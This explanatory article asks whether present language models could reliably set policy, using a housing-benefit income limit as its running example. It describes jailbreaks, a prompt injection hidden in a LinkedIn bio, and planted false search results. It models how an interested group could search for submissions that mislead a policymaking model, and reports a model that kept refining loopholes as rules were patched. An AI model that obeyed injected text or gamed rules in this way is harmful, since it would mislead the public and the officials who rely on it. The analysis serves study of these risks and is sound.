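# Could an AI reliably make policy? Adversarial examples and the unreliability of language models

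## What it would mean for an AI to make policy

An AI policymaker is an AI system whose output settles a legislative or executive decision, such as the rate of a tax or the wording of a statute. Whether governments could rely on one is an open question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Some in the field argue that present large language models (LLMs), the systems behind modern chatbots, are too brittle for the job. They claim that people can choose inputs that make these models fail, and that training a model to avoid a list of forbidden outputs does not train it to avoid bad laws. Others would still let AI make part of the decision.

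A small bill might set the income limit for a housing benefit. Only households that earn less than the limit would get help with their rent. A limit of £24,000 a year keeps the scheme cheap but leaves out many families who struggle to pay. A limit of £36,000 includes them, but the scheme then either costs far more or pays each household less. The choice depends partly on facts (rents, wages, how many people will apply) and partly on a judgement about who should come first. Tenants, landlords and the treasury will all send in evidence for the limit they prefer.

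### Adviser, drafter, decider

A model that works as an adviser leaves the decision to a person. A legislator might ask it what a limit of £30,000 would cost, or have it summarise the replies to a public consultation, and then decide. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes a member of the Vermont House of Representatives who already uses LLMs regularly to summarise bills. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, compares the role to that of a law clerk or junior attorney, whose work a manager has to check. Advice still influences the decision, because a summary leaves things out and, as AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out, the chatbot's output determines what is left out.

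An AI drafter writes the clause itself, including any number in it, and a person then reads, changes and signs it. Kolt (2026) observes in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents (models equipped by software to carry out tasks with little supervision) can already generate legislation and even constitutions. For *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six families of models write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents, with a single model playing all the delegates in each session. The 40 drafts, with 627 clauses in total, shared a core of familiar protections, such as due process, but otherwise differed: one family of models devoted half its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, another only 12%. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the method can assist human lawmakers but cannot replace them. If these differences carry over to ordinary statutes, a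 ministry's choice of model would slightly affect what its draft housing bill contains.

When an AI is a decider, the number it outputs becomes the limit without anyone having to agree to it. This role is AI policymaking in the strict sense, and it is the one in dispute.

The same model could fill all of these roles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it operates without its user's involvement, separately from its capability. The paper sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An official who must sign the housing bill is an approver, and one who can only watch the limit take effect is an observer.

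The consequences of a model's mistake depend on its role. A committee that reads a draft limit of £3,000 will strike it out, but if the model is the decider, families lose their benefit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it acts alone. The boundary between drafting and deciding can blur. An official who signs whatever the model produces has made it the decider, even if nobody approved that change.

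### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM is a neural network, made up of many simple, connected numerical units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the network's output for a given input. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at them in stages.

The first stage is pre-training. Developers gather an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After "households whose income falls below the", for example, the word "limit" should get a high probability. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network learns grammar,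 facts and the style of a statute because they help it predict the next token.

A network at this stage continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward often reflects which answers human raters preferred, but in mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers also use this later training to teach the model to refuse certain kinds of request, such as requests for instructions for building weapons. A banned output is text that a developer has specified in advance the model must not produce. Many developers add guardrails, which are separate filters that inspect the model's inputs or outputs and block some of them.

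A refusal that a model has learned in this way is a tendency spread across its weights. The program that pays the benefit contains a line that checks whether income is below £30,000, and an auditor can read that line and know what it will do for every applicant. The model has no such line, so developers mostly find out what it will refuse by testing it.

Once training is over, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula:

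$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Suppose the model has written "the limit shall be" and the next token can only be £28,000, £30,000 or £32,000, treating each figure as a single token, with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 55%, 33% and 12%, so two runs on the same question would agree on the limit only about 42% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of £28,000 rises to 71%, and as $T$ approaches 0 it approaches 100%. Leading models now usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which adds many more random choices, though different reasoning may still lead to the same figure.

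A model's answers often vary even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the variation altogether. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The differences came from rounding. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. After the engineers rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were identical. A government could therefore have a model that repeats itself exactly, including its mistakes, though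 it would run somewhat more slowly.

### Capable and unreliable at once

Present models can be unreliable and still be capable. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. As of December 2026, the strongest models prove theorems that professional mathematicians had left open, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. On many tasks of this kind they equal or surpass experts. Reliability is how dependably a system does what it can do, and it can lag behind capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability, which they define as giving the same result on repeated runs, coping with rewordings and minor faults, and attaching sensible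 confidence to answers. Reliability improved moderately on a set of customer-service tasks and barely at all on a set of open-ended research and file-handling tasks.

Those tests covered the ordinary problems of daily use. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out people trying to make the model fail, and a body that distributes public money will encounter such people.

### Inputs chosen to make a model fail

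An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a model err, and it often differs only slightly from one the model handles correctly. Suppose a model sorts letters about the housing bill into "for" and "against". It correctly files "I can hardly fault the new limit" under "for". Someone trying to fool it tests a few hundred rewordings and finds that it files "I can scarcely fault the new limit" under "against". No human reader would make that mistake, and the person who found it doesn't need to know why the model does.

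A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a housing office's chatbot might decline to write rude verse about the minister, but produce some when a visitor asks for a short play in which a clerk recites a limerick about the minister. Real attempts seek more harmful output, but the method can be about as simple. Bengio and colleagues report that such attacks have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

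In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, an email or a report, and a model that reads it treats the text as an instruction. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a software developer who was tired of automated messages from recruiters and added a note to a LinkedIn profile. The note, disguised as an administrator's command, told any AI to use the address "My Lord" and to write in the English of the year 900. A recruiter later sent a message that opened with "My Lord Arthur" and continued in something like Old English.

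Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ mainly in the access they require. To jailbreak the model that sets the housing limit, an outsider would have to send it requests, and a ministry can restrict who does that. To inject a prompt, the outsider only has to write something the model will read, and anyone can do that through a public consultation. A submission can also mislead the model without containing any instruction, if it is the sort of text on which the model makes mistakes.

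### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Average-case reliability is how often a system is right on the inputs it usually receives, while worst-case reliability is whether it stays right when someone who wants it to fail chooses the input. Worst-case reliability depends heavily on what that person is allowed to do. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore first fixes a set of admissible attacks, then considers the worst risk over that set. It distinguishes this from a milder property, how little a model's outputs change when its input changes slightly.

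A simple way to write the contrast is to let $f$ be the model, $D$ the ordinary run of inputs, and $\mathfrak{A}$ the set of changes an attacker may make, including no change at all:

$$\text{average case} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x)\ \text{is right}\big]$$

$$\text{worst case} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(a(x))\ \text{is right for every}\ a \in \mathfrak{A}\big]$$

A model's worst-case accuracy can never exceed its average-case accuracy, but it can be far lower. A model that is right 99.9% of the time could in principle have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

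In the housing bill example, the model reads a file of evidence and sets the limit. Suppose for now that everyone agrees on which limit the evidence supports, and that on ordinary files the model sets it too high once in a thousand times and otherwise gets it right. Most ministries would welcome that error rate. But a landlords' association wants a high limit, because the benefit is paid to landlords as rent. It gets access to a copy of the model and tests 2,000 versions of its submission. If each version has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of pushing the limit too high, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%, and the association can then submit that version.

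The model is no worse than before and would still score 99.9% on last year's files. But the files it receives are now chosen deliberately. The calculation also makes a simplifying assumption that errors are independent. A real model's errors cluster, so the association might find none, while a searcher who learns from near misses might need far fewer tries. It is also unclear how much access outsiders would have.

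*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) measured a gap of this kind. Shah and Ozgur built small artificial internets, with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models could not answer from memory. Six models searched them to answer 587 questions, ten times each. In one condition, the search engine worked normally. In the other, Shah and Ozgur placed one plausible but false article at the top of the first page of results and left every truthful article where it was. The accuracy of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

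The true worst case could be even lower than 18.2%, because nobody searched for the most damaging article. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Their successors may well cope better with this particular trick, but we couldn't tell from their scores on the normal search engine.

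## The case that present models are too brittle to govern

If a ministry let a model set the income limit for the housing benefit, landlords and tenants would write much of what the model read. Those who think present models too brittle for such decisions start from that fact, and add a point about training. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Neural networks that do well on ordinary inputs still fail on some inputs that people choose in order to make them fail, and present LLMs are no exception.
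2. People with an interest in the decision choose part of what an AI policymaker reads.
3. Developers cannot fully prevent present models from producing banned outputs, even though they specified those outputs in advance.
4. Avoiding bad laws is harder than avoiding banned outputs.
5. A government should not hand decisions that bind everyone, and that take years to undo, to a system that interested parties can cause to fail or that developers cannot train to avoid bad laws.

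The conclusion is that governments should not use present LLMs as AI policymakers.

The danger from outsiders would be enough to support this conclusion if one accepts the standard in the last premise. The claims about banned outputs and bad laws are meant to answer the objection that developers could train the weakness away. Developers have worked for years on preventing banned outputs, which is the easier problem, and have not finished. Those claims would also matter if no outsider interfered, since a model that has not learned to avoid bad laws might write one unprompted.

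### Where the argument comes from

No single author seems to have published the whole argument, so the list above is a reconstruction. One of its older parts comes from a 2018 exchange between two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024) revisits that exchange. Yudkowsky expected networks trained on human-labelled examples to have "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look typical but don't get the label people intended. He did not think any feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a large enough network, given enough data and trained on adversarial examples, would probably resist them. They were debating whether anyone could make advanced AI safe, not whether AI could legislate.

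In 2023 the research organisation FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that worst-case reliability might well keep lagging behind average-case ability. It worried about AI systems that help to train or check other AI systems.

The closest match on policy is *Is it time to start training AI in governance and policy-making?*, an April 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place. In it, a user called ACCount claims that training an AI to make less harmful policies, even for a politician who wants help with a terrible idea, will be much harder than training it to make fewer coding mistakes. But ACCount also expects politicians to use AI for policy-making whatever anyone tells them, and so asks whether it is time to start that training.

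### How well supported the premises are

Whether neural networks fail on chosen inputs is an empirical question, and the evidence goes back more than a decade. It began with image classifiers, where the method of attack is easiest to see. During training, an algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would alter the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can run the same calculation on the image. If $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the error, the attacker computes

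$$x' = x + \eta\,\nabla_x L(x, y)$$

where the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing the pixels raises the error fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step. People see no difference between $x$ and $x'$, but the network may label $x'$ as something absurd. Text comes in separate tokens, so an attacker cannot nudge a word by 1% and has to search among substitutions instead.

Ordinary testing can miss adversarial examples entirely. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one slightly larger than the other. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points. But the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it had to misclassify some points on each sphere.

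Defences had made limited progress by 2023. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a leading defence that could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of a standard set of photographs against very slight changes, and for 54.6% against changes three times as large, which people still could not see. The best undefended model at the time labelled 91.0% of the unaltered photographs correctly. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. These figures are old and concern images, so the claim that present LLMs are brittle has to rest on newer attacks on LLMs themselves.

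Interested parties would almost certainly choose some of the inputs, because public consultations invite them to. The government may also be an interested party. According to *AI-Generated Law* (2025), the primary concern with AI in lawmaking is that the powerful will use it to advance their own interests, and a minister's office that writes the model's instructions is well placed to do so.

It is less certain how hard these parties would search for a submission that works, but the tools look cheap. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* points out that anyone could fine-tune a model (train it further) to draft amendments, using public records of past bills and their amendments. In an experiment reported in *Can we rely on law*, a fairly small open model looked for loopholes in a set of rules. Each time the experimenters patched the rules, the model refined its loopholes to evade the new wording,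 and the process never settled. An attack on a model that reads submissions might go differently from this attack on the text of rules, but the experiment suggests that an interested party would not need a large staff to keep trying.

Present models do still sometimes produce banned outputs, though jailbreaks have become harder to find. The claim that bad laws are harder to avoid than banned outputs rests partly on a conceptual difference. A reviewer can usually recognise a banned output by reading it, but to recognise a bad law they would have to predict its effects and then judge them. It doesn't strictly follow that a model will find it harder to learn to recognise bad laws. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. If that is right, a model might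 be quite good at spotting a bad law even though its refusals are easy to get around. In a comment on the same post, Vojta Kovarik grants that present LLMs care about people's preferences and doubts only that this would hold up under pressure. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could make models immune to jailbreaks without adding filters.

The last premise is a value judgement, so no experiment will settle it. It also depends on the alternative to using a model. Lobbyists mislead human legislators too, and someone who thinks this is easy to do may prefer a brittle model.

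### What repeated tries do to a small error rate

The landlords' association that tests its submission on a copy of the ministry's model is one case of a general rule. If each of $n$ versions has an independent chance $p$ of tipping the decision,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one works}) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If each version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, and 693 tries are enough for an even chance. The approximation on the right holds when $p$ is small, and it depends only on the product $np$. If developers made the model a hundred times more reliable, the association would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries, and would need 100,000 tries to bring that chance back to 63%.

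The effect of clustered errors on this chance depends on how they cluster. If all 1,000 rewordings worked or failed together, trying them all would be no better than trying one, and the chance would stay at 0.1%. At the other extreme, if exactly one of the 1,000 worked, testing them all would always find it. A case in between may be more realistic. Suppose one file in ten is a close call, on which each version has a 1% chance of changing the decision, and the other nine are safe. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but 1,000 tries would now succeed on only about 10% of files, almost all of them close calls. That is only partly reassuring for a ministry, because close calls are often the cases people dispute.

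Learning from each try helps the attacker. Suppose the model sets the limit at £30,000, the association wants £36,000, and no single rewording gets close to that. But one rewording in ten raises the limit by £100, and the association keeps each one that does and builds on it. If the small gains add up, it needs 60 of them, which take about 600 tries.

All of this assumes that the association has a model to practise on. If the ministry kept its model private and accepted one submission from each group, the association would get a single try. But secrecy is only a partial defence, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes for image classifiers. The association might therefore practise on a public model and hope that the result transfers.

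Attackers can practise on a model more easily than on a human decision-maker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the possibility that people have adversarial examples too, which are harder to find partly because experiments on humans are expensive. A lobbyist may get two or three meetings with a minister, who will remember the last one, whereas an attacker can make each attempt on a fresh copy of a model that has no memory of the others.

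### Why government raises the stakes

When a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer, that person can ignore it or ask elsewhere. But if a model sets the income limit for a benefit, the limit applies to every household, including those that have never dealt with the model. A chatbot with millions of users also in effect applies general rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares the model's responses to policies for this reason. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some high-risk tasks even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others. But a chatbot can usually refuse without doing much harm. If a ministry declines to set an income limit, families go without the benefit, so an AI policymaker would often have no safe answer to fall back on.

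In a comment on Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, David Krueger similarly argues that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe as a robot. The robot can do more, so a slight mismatch between its values and people's can cause harm in more ways. Giving a system power over a budget likewise increases what it can do.

Attackers also have more to gain from manipulating a model that makes policy than from jailbreaking a chatbot for fun. If the higher limit were worth £20 million a year in rent to the association's members, and each test cost £1, then 1,000 tests would cost £1,000. Even a 1% chance of success would be worth £200,000 in the first year.

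Errors in law can also take a long time to fix. *AI-Generated Law* notes that a single typo nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act, the 900-page US health reform law. The Supreme Court excused the error in 2015, five years after Congress passed the law. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) describes an unnoticed flaw in existing law whose discovery forced a deputy prime minister to resign, threatened the government's majority and disrupted its normal work for about 18 months. People made both mistakes without AI, so the cases show how much damage a legal error can do, but not whether a model would make more of them.

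Officials sometimes stop a bad decision before it does damage. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that US soldiers and civil servants check the executive branch because their interests differ from the president's and they have their own duty to obey the law. A caseworker who receives an absurd income limit can question it or refuse to apply it. If the government had replaced caseworkers with AI systems too, fewer people would be able to notice the error.

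### What follows if the argument is right

The argument above is only against letting AI make the decisions, so someone can accept every premise and still want policymakers to use it. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) would allow this if policymakers stay in control, check the output against original sources and remain able to do the work without the model.

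The legal scholar Cary Coglianese reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He told Transformer that LLMs cannot supply the policy judgement that good legislation needs, because all they do is predict a sensible next word. His objection is about capability, and it looks weaker now that models trained in this way prove new theorems. The argument from brittleness would hold even if a model's judgement on ordinary cases were better than a minister's.

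*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a study that uses LLMs to simulate elected lawmakers, never lets them cast votes on their own because the models' outputs are not deterministic by default. This seems a weaker reason than brittleness, since a deterministic model that is misled by a submission once will be misled by it every time.

The argument's claims about reliability concern present models, so they don't rule out AI policymakers for ever. Davis thought in 2024 that newer experiments on image classifiers favoured Christiano's view, and that the squiggles might prove removable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* was more pessimistic about the near term but cited cryptography as a hopeful precedent, because codebreakers consistently defeated the early ciphers but the latest methods have withstood decades of expert attack.

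## The case for giving AI part of the decision

If a model doesn't set the income limit for a housing benefit, a minister or a committee will. Proponents of AI in government accept that models make mistakes but want to compare those mistakes with the ones people make now.

### The comparison with human policymakers

Coglianese and Lai argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) that officials should ask whether human or digital decision-making works better, and should not expect either to be perfect. Their shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), lists human failings. Officials get tired, forget things and favour evidence that confirms what they already believe. They can hold only a handful of variables in mind at once. Groups of officials also make disastrous decisions, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

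Lobbying and corruption strengthen the case for the model. The minister who sets the income limit may have only an hour for the file, may have met the landlords' association three times and the tenants' union once, and may own a few flats. A flawed model could still do better. Suppose that when the evidence clearly supports one limit, the minister chooses it 90% of the time and the model 99%. In those cases, rejecting the model because it sometimes errs would result in ten times as many errors.

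Proponents also point out that a ministry can test a model before relying on it. The ministry can run the same file twice, once with the main submission under the landlords' name and once under the tenants', and see whether the limit changes. That wouldn't work on a minister, who would remember the first file. Forecasting companies already test their systems this way. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they give a bot only the information available at some past date, have it predict what came next, then wipe its memory, change its instructions and try again.

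According to this argument, the government should use the model for that part of the decision if the tests favour it. Coglianese and Lai add that officials must be able to state the goal precisely, must have relevant and current data, and must check that the system improves on existing practice. Their example of a task that needs help is processing tax returns, of which the US tax authority had a backlog of up to 35 million in early 2022. Checking whether a household earns less than the limit is a similar task, but choosing the limit fails the first condition because people disagree about what the benefit is for. That may be why Coglianese makes this argument but still doubts that LLMs can supply policy judgement.

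### Honesty that can be tested

Ozzie Gooen's *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* is more ambitious. Gooen wants AI systems to advise leaders, help organisations negotiate, and watch politicians and executives for misconduct. Gooen thinks institutions could then meet standards that people alone cannot, such as 99.99% reliability in not lying or taking bribes.

That is a very high standard for a group. Suppose it means a 99.99% chance that nobody in a team of 20 takes a bribe in a given year. If the members act independently, each can have only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of taking one. If each member were 99.9% reliable, about one team in 50 would include someone who took a bribe.

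Few leaders would agree to have other people watch them around the clock. Gooen suggests that an AI watcher could report serious misconduct and keep everything else private. Human evaluators could test the watcher without seeing the private material, which would ease the problem of who oversees the overseers. Developers could also design AI systems from the start to allow constant monitoring.

Testing at this standard is feasible for a model. To be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1 in 10,000 improper offers, an auditor needs $n$ tests without a single failure, where

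$$0.9999^{\,n} \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so } n \ge 29{,}956$$

Testers could quickly try 30,000 offers on a model, which nobody could do with a minister. But the results apply only to offers like the ones they tried. A lobbyist could invent a new kind of offer, or get a copy of the model and run as many trials to look for an offer that works.

Gooen responds to the objection that putting AI into positions of power is dangerous by proposing that institutions begin with tightly restricted systems that have no executive powers. For sensitive actions, Gooen suggests requiring approval from both a person and an AI, since the two fail in different ways and few tricks would work on both. In the comments under the article, Gooen describes the aim as "augmenting" existing institutions and does not recommend replacing top executives with AI any time soon.

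### Why trust AI to drive but not to legislate?

François Chaubard would go further and give AI much of the government's work now, while conceding that today's AI is not ready for very difficult problems. Chaubard's *In 100 years, do we want our current politicians running the show* asks why people would trust AI to drive them, trade their shares and diagnose disease, but not to set business taxes or decide how much to spend on roads. Chaubard dismisses the worry that an AI might go badly wrong, because it applies equally to self-driving cars and people ride in those anyway.

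One reason to treat self-driving cars and AI tax policy differently is that people agree on what a crash is. A company can count crashes per million miles and compare the rate with human drivers'. The effects of a business tax take years to appear, and even then economists may disagree about what caused them and voters may disagree about whether they were good. Another reason is that hardly anyone gains from causing a particular car to crash, whereas many firms gain from a lower tax rate. A safety record from ordinary roads is therefore decent evidence about future journeys, but a record of good tax decisions is weaker evidence about decisions that lobbyists will try to influence.

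Chaubard's question has more force for the parts of government that resemble driving, such as deciding which roads to resurface first. Mistakes there show up fairly soon, and most people can recognise them.

### Writing the algorithm into the law

A legislature could also put a learning algorithm into the law itself. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) uses its title to mean regulation in which a complex algorithm, or another artificial agent, defines a legal norm or guides how officials apply it. In one of the paper's examples, a pollution standard is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts its targets as factories change their behaviour. In another, the legislature sets the goal of slowing an epidemic as much as possible, and an algorithm keeps recalculating who should get vaccines.

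Their first argument in favour is that this would force lawmakers to be explicit. Many such systems learn by minimising a cost function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each outcome, and someone has to write the formula. For the housing benefit, a very simple one might be

$$C(L) = v\,H(L) + S(L)$$

where $L$ is the income limit, $S(L)$ is what the scheme costs, $H(L)$ is the number of struggling households it leaves out, and $v$ is how much the legislature would spend to include one more of them. Suppose a limit of £24,000 costs £300 million and leaves out 40,000 struggling households, while a limit of £36,000 costs £600 million and leaves out 10,000. The higher limit then has the lower cost whenever $v$ is above £10,000. A minister can choose £24,000 today without ever saying what it is worth to help a family. Lawmakers who wrote the formula would have to publish a figure, and voters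 could object to it.

Cuéllar and Huq add that the rule could adapt to new conditions, such as rising rents, without a new statute, and that it would leave less room for regulators who are lazy or too close to an industry to bend the law later. Discretion would shift to the people who choose the goal, the data and the code, and interest groups could try to capture them instead. Cuéllar and Huq also warn that a badly specified goal or deliberate interference could make the rule drift, and that an adaptable law might let a long-gone majority keep governing. They suggest auditing the law regularly for bias and possibly repealing it if it fails an audit.

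The benefit of explicitness is harder to get with an LLM. A ministry could instruct a model to value each household at £10,000, but it couldn't point to a line of code that guaranteed the model did so. The ministry could regain some of this benefit by having the model estimate $H$ and $S$ and using a formula written by people to make the choice, but anyone who wanted a different limit would then try to influence the estimates.

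### How well AI forecasts

Policymakers have to predict what their rules will do, and AI has become very good at some kinds of prediction. On 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, and another AI came second. Entrants predicted things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times reports that a single developer built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It also notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only about the next four months.

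A more controlled comparison put the ten best bots, combined as a team, against ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

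A third comparison is more disputed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human predictions dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams do better. It added that some systems might be copying prediction markets, since the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Wilson's comparison doesn't depend on old human forecasts and supports a similar conclusion.

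AI forecasts are also cheaper and faster. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while one AI company produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A ministry could therefore ask about fifty versions of a bill instead of one. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that being able to ask more questions matters because a single probability rarely tells anyone what to do. Decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change that likelihood.

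### From predicting events to choosing policies

Most contest questions ask what will happen, whereas a policymaker needs to know what each option would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why even a correct "if" forecast can mislead. Imagine that rents are already climbing in half of all years. The government raises the income limit in 80% of those years and in 20% of the others. Rents go up the following year with probability 70% if they were already climbing and 30% if not, whatever the limit. A perfect forecaster would then give these answers:

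$$P(\text{rents rise} \mid \text{limit raised}) = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$$

$$P(\text{rents rise} \mid \text{limit not raised}) = 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 38\%$$

In this example, raising the limit has no effect on the chance of a rent rise, though it appears to add 24 percentage points. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

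More recent evidence on cause and effect is encouraging. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The results came out after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, made 862 forecasts across 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for forecasts that used the average effect from the other papers. For an annual income with a standard deviation of £10,000, the model's median error would be about £530.

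The mean error was 0.098, nearly twice the median, so some forecasts missed by a lot. But the forecast ranges were about right for five of the six models Vivalt tested, with between 75% and 83% of results falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%. The main doubt is whether this accuracy extends to national laws, which rarely come with a detailed trial plan and may change the behaviour of landlords and employers as well as claimants.

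Good forecasts also don't determine which policy to choose. Vivalt ranked the forecast effects by the average expected result and by an optimistic one (the 90th percentile). Depending on the model, switching between the rankings replaced 21% to 40% of the top tenth. Two ministers with the same forecasts could therefore choose different policies because one was more willing to take risks.

### Ordinary cases and manipulated ones

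Nobody wrote those trial plans to mislead GPT-6 Astra, and few people gain from fooling a bot in a forecasting contest. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) shows that a little misleading text can make models much less accurate. Four models answered questions about 40 real policies whose effects researchers had already measured. With a plain question, they were right 80.8% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy fell to 57.1%. On questions with three possible answers, it fell from 72% to 34.2%, about the same as guessing.

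GPT-5.2, the best of the four, resisted the invented consensus much better. It scored 96.3% across five equally common types of prompt, so even if all its errors were on questions that cited the consensus, it got at least 81% of those right. This supports the proponents' hope that better models will be harder to mislead, at least by a crude trick not tailored to them.

A proponent can include manipulation in the comparison with people. Let $q$ be the share of files on which someone skilled tries to mislead whoever decides. Suppose the model is right on 99% of ordinary files and 20% of manipulated ones, and the minister on 90% and 80%. The model is right more often overall only if

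$$0.99(1-q) + 0.20q > 0.90(1-q) + 0.80q$$

which means that $q$ must be below about 13%. For a bill that moves millions of pounds, the real share could easily be higher. These figures are invented, though, and the conclusion depends heavily on how easily people are manipulated. If the minister also fell to 20%, the model would do at least as well at any value of $q$. So evidence that AI beats the average politician on ordinary files cannot answer the worst-case objection, and evidence that a model can be fooled cannot show that a minister is safer.

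How much this matters depends on what a proponent wants AI to do. Gooen wants it to advise and monitor, and *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* would have it search, compare and draft. These uses are all compatible with the argument from brittleness. Alexander would go further and let AI make decisions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, he compares the state to a service provider and says that if "robot legislators" do the job better than people, we should automate it, as we would rubbish collection. He also argues that powerful AI will make human rulers more dangerous, because would-be tyrants will no longer need workers and soldiers to cooperate. But his proposals are openly speculative and assume AI systems that reliably serve human interests, so they give little support to handing decisions to present models. Even so, Albania has already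 given an AI system called Diella the title of minister, and the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI in lawmaking.

Cuéllar and Huq's pollution standard is harder to classify. People choose its goal, but the algorithm can set each new target without anyone's approval, so it is a policymaker in the strict sense. A factory that worked out how the algorithm responds to emissions reports would have good reason to adjust its own reports.

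## Whether outsiders could steer an AI policymaker through what it reads

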